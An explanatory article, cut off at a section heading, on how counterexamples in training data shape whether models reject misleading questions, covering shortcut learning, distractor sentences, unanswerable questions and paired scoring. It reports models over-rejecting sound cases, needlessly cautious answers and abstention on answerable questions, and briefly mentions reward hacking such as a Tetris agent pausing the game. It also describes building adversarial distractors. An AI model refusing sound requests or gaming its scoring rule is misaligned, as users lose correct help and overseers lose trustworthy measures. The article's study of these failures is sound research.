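# How Training Data Affects Whether AI Models Reject Misleading Cases

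## What makes a case misleading, and what a training set can teach about it

In machine learning, a misleading case is an input whose surface features point to a plausible but wrong answer. Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash, so the right answer is to drive. If the person only wants to buy a gift card there, the question looks nearly the same, but walking is right. The gift-card question is a sound case, which is an input that may look like a misleading case but whose obvious answer is right.

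The car-wash question spread across social media in February 2026, after four chat assistants all recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test by the company Opper AI in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials, although the question needs no specialist knowledge. One explanation for such failures is the training data. If nearly every example with a nearby destination has walking as its answer, a model can score well by following the distance and ignoring the errand. Researchers have tried to correct this by changing the examples, in work on reading comprehension, questions that people write to fool a model, matching images to captions, questions about images, unanswerable problems in reinforcement learning, trick questions and altered puzzles, false claims from users and other sources, and models that grade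 other models' answers.

### Shortcuts and counterexamples

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by location.

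Many rules fit any given set of training examples. Some fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Others work on the new examples too. With the stars and moons, at least three rules do: one based on shape, one based on location, and one that counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on examples from the same source therefore can't reveal which of the three a model learned. Only the shape rule keeps working when size and position vary.

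A shortcut is a rule that relies on a surface cue and fails when that cue doesn't match the right answer. It works on typical examples, which are the training examples where the usual cue and the right answer agree. A counterexample is a training example where following the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For a model that has learned to detect cows by the grass under them, a photograph of a cow on a beach is a counterexample. Simply collecting more data adds few counterexamples, because cows mostly stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large data sets usually contain many shortcuts.

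One form of counterexample is the contrast pair, which consists of two nearly identical examples with different right answers. Li and colleagues showed human raters 141 candidate scenarios and kept 100 pairs. The car-wash scenario failed that check. In one pair that passed, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the action that the raters preferred, because a couch is too heavy to carry. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made similar small edits to the test examples of ten language data sets. Models did markedly worse on the edited versions, by up to 25%.

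An adversarially written example is written by a person or program to make a particular model fail. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing process because examples aimed at one model tend to reflect its quirks. A hard negative is a wrong answer or caption that is made to look very similar to the right one and that the model learns to reject in training. For a picture of two dogs face to face, a hard negative could be the same caption with "cats" in place of "dogs".

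Some questions do not have the expected sort of answer. A question about the year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize contains a false premise, or untrue assumption, because he won only one. The right response is to correct the assumption. When information is missing, the right response is abstention, which means saying that the question cannot be answered or that the answer is not known. For a verifier, a model trained to judge whether an answer or a step in it is correct, the misleading case is a wrong solution that reads like a good one.

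### Where the examples enter training

Language models usually go through more than one stage of training, and an "example" is different in each. In pretraining, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Nobody labels the text, so its cues are the patterns in what people wrote. Many image models learn at this stage from pictures and the captions that came with them.

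Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of inputs, each paired with the output the developers want. Most experiments with counterexamples change the data at this stage, because a researcher can add a thousand questions to the set and keep everything else the same.

Preference training compares two or more responses to the same input. A person or another model marks which is better, and training makes that kind of response more likely. These comparisons can introduce shortcuts. For example, if the better responses also happen to be longer, length becomes a cue for which response is better.

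In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training data are then the problems and the scoring rule, and a loophole in the rule acts as a shortcut. Researchers call exploiting such a loophole reward hacking. Geirhos and colleagues describe an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so it could never lose.

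### What is left to gain once a model follows the cue

A simple calculation shows why a model may learn little from a few counterexamples and the wrong thing from too many. The calculation assumes a task where half the correct answers are yes and half are no. A cue in the input matches the correct answer in all but a fraction p of the training examples, and these exceptions are split equally between yes and no. The rest of the input always contains enough information to determine the answer.

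A model in training assigns a probability to each answer and incurs a loss of −log2 of the probability that it gave to the right one. An even guess costs 1 bit, and full confidence in the right answer costs nothing. A predictor that uses only the cue does best by giving probability 1 − p to the answer that the cue indicates. It then loses −log2(1 − p) bits on each typical example and −log2 p bits on each counterexample, which comes on average to

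H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

A model that used the whole input could reduce the loss to zero, so H(p) is also the amount by which a model that relies on the cue can still lower its loss by using the rest of the input.

| Share of counterexamples, p | Right answers from the cue alone | Remaining loss H(p), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.72 |
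| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 90%, by answering against the cue | 0.47 |

With one counterexample in a hundred, the cue alone removes 0.92 of the original 1 bit of loss. The cue-only predictor loses about 6.6 bits on each counterexample, against 0.014 on a typical example, but counterexamples are too rare to raise the average much. The first ones added have the largest effect. Raising their share from 1% to 5% more than triples the remaining loss, while raising it from 20% to 50% adds only about two fifths.

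The curve falls again once p passes one half. At p = 0.9, the cue points to the wrong answer nine times in ten, so a model can be right nine times in ten by always choosing the opposite answer. A data set made up almost entirely of misleading cases therefore teaches a new shortcut of rejecting whatever looks obvious, which fails on sound cases.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, ran something close to this calculation as an experiment. They trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on sets of 4,000 or 5,000 reading-comprehension questions and varied the share of counterexamples from none to all. Without counterexamples, the model did far better on typical examples, where the shortcut worked, than on counterexamples, where it failed. The two scores drew level at a share of 0.7 for a shortcut that looks for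 the answer in the first sentence, 0.8 for one that relies on a telltale word in the answer options, and 0.9 for one that picks the option that shares the most words with the passage and question. Larger shares lowered the scores on typical examples, as the calculation suggests.

These turning points lie well above one half, probably because the tasks are not yes/no questions. Knowing that an answer is outside the first sentence does not tell the model where it is, so even a large majority of counterexamples does not give it a simple opposite rule. Equalizing scores is also a different goal from reducing the largest remaining loss. For two other shortcuts, which match the wording of the question or the type of the answer (a date, a name), typical examples kept their advantage at almost every share of counterexamples, so changing the mixture was not enough.

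### What the calculation leaves out

H(p) does not reflect how easily a network can pick up each feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built artificial data sets with two features and made the less reliable one more prominent. When it was prominent enough, networks relied on it too heavily, for example when it was right 85% of the time and the other feature was right 90% of the time. An image classifier likewise relied too heavily on the colour of a large circle when the colour of a smaller square was more reliable. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more of it.

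Predictivity and availability are related, however. In an experiment in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the right label increased. If that holds more widely, counterexamples make a shortcut both less predictive and less available.

It is less clear whether an easy shortcut needs more counterexamples or fewer. Shinoda and colleagues found that the shortcuts their models learned most readily needed a smaller share of counterexamples. They cite a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues on simple grammatical tasks, which found that cues that were easier to extract needed more. The two studies measured ease differently. They also judged success differently, the first by equal scores on both kinds of example and the second by low error on counterexamples. These differences may account for some of the disagreement, but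 a developer could not get a recommended share from either study.

The formula's other large omission is prior knowledge. At p = 0 it gives zero, because the cue and the intended feature fit the training data equally well. Which one the model follows then depends on what it had already learned. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Learning Which Features Matter*, using versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million to about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned the models on sentences that two rules could sort equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Models with little pretraining could detect the grammatical feature when it was the only one available, but followed the superficial one when both fitted. The version with the most pretraining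 favoured the grammatical feature with some regularity, and needed few or no counterexamples to do so reliably. The tests used counterexample shares of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%.

A small share of counterexamples can raise a model's score a lot, even though by the formula a share of 0.1% leaves only about 0.01 bits to gain. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2022), counterexamples making up 2% of the fine-tuning data raised a model's score on one grammar test from 12 to 99. On another test, they raised the score from 95 to 98. The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned the right feature in pretraining, and the counterexamples only had to get the model to use it. A model that lacked the feature could instead lower its training loss by memorising the few counterexamples, and would learn nothing that applies to new ones.

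### Four measurements

A team that has added counterexamples to a training set needs four measurements to find out what the model learned from them.

The most obvious thing a training set can improve is a model's accuracy on new misleading cases of the kind it contains. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) described a way to test this by fine-tuning a model on a small number of examples from a difficult test collection and checking whether the failures go away. They went away for some collections but not for others. If a few examples fix the failures, the original training set probably had a gap, and if they don't, the problem may be in the model.

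A team also needs to test its model on kinds of misleading cases that were absent from the training data. Improvement on these is called transfer, and it should not be assumed. The reading-comprehension models that Shinoda and colleagues trained picked up a mixture of shortcuts, so counterexamples to one shortcut could leave the others in place. New wording alone is a weaker test than a new kind of trick. Warstadt and colleagues tested their models on sentence patterns that differed from the training patterns, so the models could not rely on recognizing a familiar template, but the test still set the same two features against each other.

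Sound cases that look misleading test whether a model over-rejects, meaning that it rejects, corrects or declines sound cases. For example, it might tell someone buying a gift card to take the car. Ordinary test sets may contain few sound cases that look misleading, so researchers usually have to write them.

The remaining measurement is general ability, meaning performance on ordinary tasks without tricks. Losses in general ability are common enough to check for. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a study of reasoning about tables, fine-tuning on altered examples raised scores on altered test examples but lowered them on the original test sets. Its authors suspected that the model had been exploiting accidental patterns in the original data. If so, part of the drop occurred because the model lost a shortcut that had raised its scores on the original tests, and a wider set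 of tasks would be needed to distinguish this from a loss of skill.

### Why misleading and sound cases need a joint score

On a test with 100 misleading cases and their 100 sound twins, a model that accepts every obvious answer scores 50%, because it gets all the sound cases right and all the misleading ones wrong. A model that rejects every obvious answer also scores 50%, because it gets all the misleading cases right and all the sound ones wrong. Neither model gets both cases in any pair right. If the test had only misleading cases, the second model would score 100%.

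Gardner and colleagues count a set of near-identical examples as a success only when the model answers all of them correctly. They call this measure contrast consistency. In one of their examples, "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" describes the talks, while in another, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A program that always attaches such phrases to the nearest noun will get the first right and the second wrong, so it fails the pair.

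In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) calculated how many pairs a model can get fully right at a given accuracy. If it answers *a* of the 2*n* cases in *n* pairs correctly, the number of fully correct pairs is at most *a*/2, rounded down, and at least *a* − *n*, or zero when *a* is no more than *n*. With 100 pairs and 100 right answers, the number can be anywhere from 0 to 50. The sentence-parsing program that Gardner and colleagues had tested was about 55% accurate but got only 17% of the pairs fully right. Scattering the same number of right answers at random would have completed about 30%. The program therefore tended to get only one member of a pair right, as it would if it used a shortcut, though a difference in difficulty between the two members could produce the same pattern.

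In July 2026, Li and colleagues applied paired scoring to ten language models, using their 100 validated pairs. They recorded how often each model chose the cautious action (driving, in the car-wash question) on the misleading versions and on the sound ones. The difference between the two rates is 1 for a model that always tells the versions apart and 0 for a model that follows any fixed policy.

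| Respondent | Cautious choice, misleading version | Cautious choice, sound twin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Always cautious | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always obvious | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a real obstacle. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the misleading versions alone and fourth on the paired score. In 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually gave the cautious answer to both versions. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to select the pairs for the test.

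A second experiment shows that a model can give the right answer without relying much on the reason it is right. Li and colleagues took seven models whose internal probabilities they could read and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, with a trip to a coffee shop for comparison. A model whose answer depended on the need to bring the car would favour driving by about the same margin at every distance. None of the seven did. Their preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance much as it did for the coffee shop, and the whole curve was only shifted towards driving. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered the car-wash question correctly, but its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away. If it had been tested only on the misleading question, it would have seemed to be the one model that understood the problem.

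A test without sound cases can also miss the harm a remedy does. Li and colleagues tried a prompt that told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the question was absent. Accuracy on the misleading versions barely changed, but needless caution on the matching sound versions rose by 31 percentage points. The experiment changed the prompt, not the training data, but a training set full of counterexamples could have the same effect.

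A test with sound cases can still be graded wrongly. When Li and colleagues included the hidden obstacle from the misleading version in a grading model's instructions, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the sound versions as wrong. When they gave the same model only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched the recorded choices every time.

Gardner and colleagues state that paired tests can show that a model has failed to learn a distinction but cannot confirm that it has learned one, because nobody can write out every near neighbour of a question. For example, a model might answer correctly about couches and lamps but still be wrong about pianos.

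## Reading comprehension: distractor sentences and questions without an answer

In the reading-comprehension tests of the late 2010s, a model received a question and a short passage, and had to mark the words in the passage that answered the question. Many researchers used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. In mid-2017 the best model scored 84.7 and humans scored 91.2.

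Every question in the first version of SQuAD had an answer in its paragraph. A model could therefore pick the phrase that fitted best without checking whether it answered the question. The answer was usually in a sentence that resembled the question, so looking for shared words was a good shortcut. Some of the early experiments with counterexamples in training data aimed to make this shortcut fail.

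### Building a distractor sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each test paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model that had answered correctly changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

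They built such sentences in four steps. Their running example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. Here it picks "Central Park".
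3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each repair the grammar, and three others throw out versions that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the right answer.

The new sentence answers a different question, so the right answer stays the same. In the main test, Jia and Liang tried every surviving version on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In a milder test, where they added one version at random, the average was about 47. Humans lost only 3.4 points on the milder test but 13.1 on the main one, largely because taking the worst of several answers also counts ordinary mistakes.

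The errors seem to be caused by word overlap between the question and the added sentence. For the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for humans. The models were also less likely to fail on short questions. Changing one word reduces the resemblance between a question and the added sentence more when the question is short.

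These scores come from systems built before large-scale pretraining became standard, and later models did better without training on any counterexamples. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, fine-tuned three pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, on the same SQuAD questions. The three scored between 64 and 71 with distractors much like those in the milder test. Chat models in 2026 are far larger still and train on far more varied text, so neither set of scores indicates how often a planted sentence misleads them. The car-wash experiments show that some current models still follow surface cues, but those experiments test a missing consideration rather than a distracting one.

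### Retraining, then moving the distractor

Jia and Liang also retrained one of the models they tested, BiDAF, on the original SQuAD examples together with copies that contained distractors. To save money, they generated these distractors without crowdworkers. Retraining raised the score on paragraphs with distractors from 34.8 to 70.4 and lowered the score on ordinary paragraphs from 75.8 to 75.1. But the improvement mostly disappeared when they put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage", for example. On these paragraphs, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original model scored 34.3.

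Their explanation is that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. It can't have always ignored the last sentence, since some ordinary questions have their answers there and its score on ordinary questions hardly changed. It more likely learned to recognize the particular look of the added sentences, but either way it learned a new shortcut from the counterexamples.

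In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tried to remove it. They inserted each distractor at a random place in the paragraph and drew the fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the right type. Examples with distractors made up 20% of the training data. The table gives F1 scores for a model stronger than BiDAF.

| Training data | No distractor | Distractor at end | Distractor at start | Random position | At start, new fake answers |
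|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With Jia and Liang's distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Training on the varied data lowered the score by about one point on ordinary questions and by 2.6 points on the exact kind of distractor that Jia and Liang had used, but the model handled distractors in any position. Varying the position accounted for most of the gain. A model that saw distractors only at the start during training scored 79.8 when the test put them at the start and 60.2 when it put them at the end. Training with a fixed list of fake answers lowered the score by only 3.4 points when the test used new ones.

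Wang and Bansal also gave the model an extra input that marked words in the question or passage that had a synonym or antonym in the other, since many distractors depend on an antonym. With ordinary training, this raised the score on distractors by only about 2 points, to 44.6. Ordinary SQuAD questions gave the model few occasions to learn how to use antonyms. When they combined the extra input with training on the varied distractors, the score rose to 78.9 and nearly all of the loss on ordinary questions disappeared.

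In all of these tests, the misleading sentence is made by altering the question. They show transfer to new positions and names, but they don't test a different kind of trick.

### Which shortcuts yield to a larger share of counterexamples

Unlike Wang and Bansal, Shinoda and colleagues compared different shares of counterexamples. The turning points of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 given earlier come from that experiment. They mainly wanted to know whether the share needed to counter a shortcut depends on how easily models learn that shortcut.

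Each shortcut has a rule that sorts questions into those it solves and those it does not. The three passage shortcuts are answer position, which looks in the first sentence; word matching, which looks in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question; and type matching, which works when the passage contains only one item of the right type, such as a single date. The two multiple-choice shortcuts are overlap with the passage and question, and the telltale word, which is "and" in RACE, a collection of exam questions.

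To find out which shortcuts models prefer, Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions that every shortcut for the task could solve, then tested them on questions where just one shortcut worked. The models preferred answer position to word matching and type matching on both data sets. In multiple choice, they relied more on overlap at first and more on the telltale word later in training. This may be because a pretrained model can already detect repeated words but needs hundreds of training steps to learn that one word goes with right answers. RoBERTa did better than BERT on passage questions that no shortcut could solve. The two have the same architecture, so pretraining made a difference here too.

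A second experiment measured, in bits, how easy each shortcut was to learn. The researchers trained a model on a small portion of a data set, had it predict the answers in the next portion, added that portion to the training data and repeated the process. They then summed −log2 of the probability that the model gave to each right answer. An easy shortcut makes this total smaller because it lowers the early losses. With BERT on SQuAD, the total was 4,650 bits when only answer position worked, 4,940 when only word matching worked and 5,750 when only type matching worked. On RACE, it was 520 bits for the telltale word and 4,160 for overlap. Unlike BERT, RoBERTa needed fewer bits to learn SQuAD with word matching than with answer position.

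Shinoda and colleagues also changed the weights of trained models in random directions and plotted the loss. The loss stayed low over a wider region for models that had learned the preferred shortcuts. Training may reach such regions more easily, which would explain the preference, but the evidence consists of visual comparisons of the plots.

The turning points follow the same order of ease. Answer position was the only passage shortcut with a turning point, and in multiple choice the telltale word reached its turning point with a smaller share of counterexamples than overlap did. H(p) gives every shortcut the same curve, so these differences must come from something it leaves out, such as ease of learning. The pattern was seen in only five shortcuts and two data sets, which is little support for a general rule.

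Changing the mixture did not close the gap for word matching and type matching, so Shinoda and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to change the training method, for example by using a second model that captures the shortcut so that the main model learns something else. Another possible reason for the gap is that typical examples are easier in themselves. A question about a date, for instance, is easier for any reader when the passage contains one date than when it contains three. If so, a model that never used the shortcut would still score higher on typical examples, and no mixture of training data should be expected to make the two scores equal.

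### Questions that the passage cannot answer

A passage with distractor sentences still contains the right answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced questions that the passage does not answer. Its data set, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 of these unanswerable questions to the existing answerable ones. A model must abstain on the unanswerable questions and scores zero on any that it answers.

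Crowdworkers wrote up to five unanswerable questions for each paragraph and were shown the existing answerable questions as inspiration. Each new question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and later the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A reader asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" might wrongly answer with the name of the act. The crowdworkers had no model to test their questions on, unlike people in later experiments who wrote questions to fool one.

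Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the questions. In 41, the writer had used an antonym or swapped a name, number or date, much as Jia and Liang's program did. Fifteen asked about something the paragraph rules out, such as a service that a company gave away unconditionally when the paragraph says the offer had conditions. Another 24 asked for information that isn't in the paragraph. Seven were mislabelled, because the paragraph did answer them.

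The best of three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 66.3 on its test set, while humans scored 89.5. The same architecture had scored 85.8 on the first version of SQuAD. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set. About half of the models' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answer that the question's writer had marked.

Automatically generated questions were much easier for models to learn than questions written by people. One method paired an existing question with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen because it shared words with the question. Another used the word swaps from the first step of Jia and Liang's procedure. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the models on each kind separately, always with the same articles. The best scores were 83.0 for the mismatched paragraphs, 89.6 for the word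 swaps and 67.6 for the questions that people wrote. This comparison doesn't test whether training on the human-written questions helps with other kinds.

### When models abstain on answerable questions

Training on unanswerable questions should discourage a model from accepting any plausible phrase, which might protect it against distractors. Tran and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each of their three models once on the first version of SQuAD and once on SQuAD 2.0. The table gives F1 scores on answerable questions, without and then with a distractor.

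| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, not allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 / 63.8 | 78.4 / 55.2 | 88.5 / 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 / 70.5 | 84.8 / 58.0 | 91.4 / 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 / 68.6 | 85.8 / 58.9 | 91.3 / 75.8 |

Training on unanswerable questions lowered scores on answerable ones by 6 to 10 points, even without a distractor. The loss disappeared when the researchers removed the option to abstain, so all of it came from abstaining on answerable questions, which is a simple form of over-rejection.

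With the first training set, adding a distractor sentence changed 24.5% of RoBERTa's answers from right to wrong. With SQuAD 2.0, that figure fell to 8.0%, but another 20.5% changed from right to "unanswerable". The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 was better at rejecting the fake answer but often failed to give the correct one.

The third column shows that the models did learn something useful about distractors. When they had to answer, all three scored 5 to 7 points higher than their counterparts from the first training set. They also did better on four of five other question-answering data sets. However, a developer can remove the option to abstain only when every question is known to have an answer, so removing it helps diagnose the problem but does not fix it.

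To find out what triggered the abstentions, Tran and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the question with "not" and a fake answer. A person would easily see that such a sentence is irrelevant. The models switched from a right answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of the questions, and F1 fell by nearly 60 points. Tran and colleagues hypothesize that the models find the sentence most similar to the question and judge from that sentence alone whether an answer exists. Most of SQuAD 2.0 would reinforce this habit, since its unanswerable questions tend to differ from a sentence in the paragraph by some small contradiction. The habit extends the old shortcut of taking the answer from the best-matching sentence by adding abstention when that sentence doesn't quite match.

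### A new loss and second answers

Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, traced the problem to two features of the standard training. The first is the loss. A model of this type gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score *s* for being the start of the answer and a score *e* for being the end. The loss converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the text and penalizes the model when the true start and end have low probability. These probabilities have no natural way to represent a missing answer, so models are usually trained to treat a special marker in front of the text as the answer.

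Tran and Kretchmar replaced this with a sum of two losses,

L = 2 L_QA + L_tag.

L_QA is the standard loss, except that for an unanswerable question it spreads the target evenly, with 1/*n* on each of the *n* tokens. L_tag treats every token as a separate yes/no question. For the start scores it adds up, over all tokens,

−*y* log σ(*s*) − (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(*s*)),

where *y* is 1 for the true start and 0 elsewhere, and σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), with e here the base of natural logarithms. The end scores get the same treatment. When a question has no answer, every *y* is 0, so training pushes all the scores below zero. The model then abstains if even the best combination of a start and an end has a negative total. The standard loss only compares tokens with one another, whereas L_tag also gives the scores a fixed zero point.

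The second feature is in the data, where every SQuAD question has either one answer or none. Tran and Kretchmar therefore gave about 20% of the answerable questions a second answer. They ran ten trained models on each question with unrelated passages, took the phrase that the models picked most often, and had a ChatGPT model turn the question and that phrase into a statement. They put the statement at a random place in the question's own passage and counted both answers as right. In one case, a passage about the UN's genocide convention gained a sentence that credits an invented "Resolution 46/3". The statement is false, but it answers the question, which a distractor does not. A model that trains on such passages can't assume that only one sentence answers the question.

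The table gives average F1 scores for the same three pretrained models, all trained on SQuAD 2.0. The "search-style" questions come from SQuAD AGent, a data set built by automatically pairing questions with passages that do not answer them.

| Test questions | Standard training | New loss only | New loss and second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| Unanswerable, written by people | 76.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
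| Unanswerable, search-style | 47.3 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Answerable, with distractor | 55.4 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| Answerable, with negated distractor | 29.7 | 26.3 | 62.0 |

The new loss accounts for most of the improvement on search-style questions, a kind absent from the training data, but it did not protect against distractors. Adding second answers did, and it more than doubled the score on negated distractors. Because those questions are answerable but look unanswerable, this is a large reduction in one kind of over-rejection. Over-rejection did not disappear, though, since the score on ordinary answerable questions fell by 4.9 points. When Tran and Kretchmar added second answers to the first version of SQuAD, where every question is answerable, and left out L_tag, the score with distractors rose from 66.7 to 73.8 and the ordinary score fell by only 0.2 points. The drop in the ordinary score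 therefore seems to depend on the model having the option to abstain.

Transfer was weaker in the other direction. Models with standard training on search-style questions scored 78.8 on new questions of that kind but only 27.4 on unanswerable questions written by people. The new method raised the second score to only 34.1. Search-style questions apparently taught the models to notice when a passage is on the wrong subject, which helps little when one word has changed. However, these models were less prone to over-reject. With standard training, they scored 65.5 on answerable questions with a distractor, 10 points more than the models trained on SQuAD 2.0.

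### A parallel in sentence inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, and models for it also learned to rely on shared words. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and the two sentences share most of their words. "The actor was paid by the judge" shares the same words with that conclusion but does not imply it.

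McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for misleading cases in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. They found 2,158 pairs in which the first sentence contained every word of the second and implied it, but only 261 in which it contained every word and did not imply it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them with another shortcut. The researchers then built a test called HANS from 30 sentence patterns, half supporting the shortcuts and half contradicting them. BERT and three older models were almost always right on the patterns that support the shortcuts. On those that contradict them, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, where guessing would give 50%.

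Adding 30,000 examples of the same 30 patterns to the training data largely fixed this for BERT without hurting its performance on MNLI. Since the model could have memorized the patterns, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training several times, leaving out some patterns each time. The table shows BERT's accuracy on six patterns that were missing from one of these training sets.

| First sentence | Proposed conclusion | Right answer | MNLI only | With the other patterns added |
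|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% | 100% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | No | 50% | 100% |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | No | 2% | 10% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | Yes | 100% | 3% |
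| The actor and the professor shouted. | The professor shouted. | Yes | 98% | 38% |
| The athlete who the judges saw called the manager. | The judges saw the athlete. | Yes | 98% | 20% |

After the extra training, BERT's accuracy reached 100% on two of the three misleading patterns but collapsed on all three sound patterns. In a test without sound cases, this would have looked like excellent transfer. BERT rejected the conclusion after "because" almost as often as after "unless", so it had not learned the difference between the two words.

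Other patterns transferred better. BERT did well on sentences that begin with words like "certainly" and "probably" even when the training data included no such sentences, whether the right answer was yes or no. The extra training also helped on a separate collection of comparisons, such as whether one animal being no nastier than another implies the reverse. The gain was large for short sentences and modest for long ones. By contrast, when the training data included only misleading passive sentences, BERT got none of the passives whose right answer was yes. McCoy and colleagues think it had probably learned to answer no to every passive.

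## Questions written to fool a model: a randomised comparison

People are less predictable than a program that builds distractors. In adversarial data collection, they also see a model's answer to each question as they write it, so they can search for whatever that model gets wrong. The method is appealing because writers can supply counterexamples to shortcuts that nobody has identified in advance.

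To test whether questions written to fool a model make better training data than ordinary ones, a researcher has to keep the writers, passages and number of questions the same. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) did this in a randomised experiment, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*.

### Random assignment and equal training sets

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, another pretrained model, or to write ordinary questions without a model. All the workers drew on the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. They wrote five questions for each passage they saw and marked the answers in the text.

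All writers earned $0.75 for each set of five questions. Those who wrote against a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so fooling it on all five doubled their pay. An answer counted as wrong if its F1 was below 40. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least a fifth of those checked were faulty. Of the 984 people who took part, 741 wrote questions. Over seven months, they produced more than 150,000 question-answer pairs, about 50,000 in each group, at a cost of about $50,000.

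The researchers then drew three training sets of equal size from this material. For example, if three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into the first set. Three questions drawn at random from the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT, went into the second, and three random ordinary questions on the passage went into the third. Each set had about 11,300 training examples. The same procedure for ELECTRA gave sets of about 14,600 (the paper gives both 14,556 and 14,700).

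### Gains on adversarial tests and losses elsewhere

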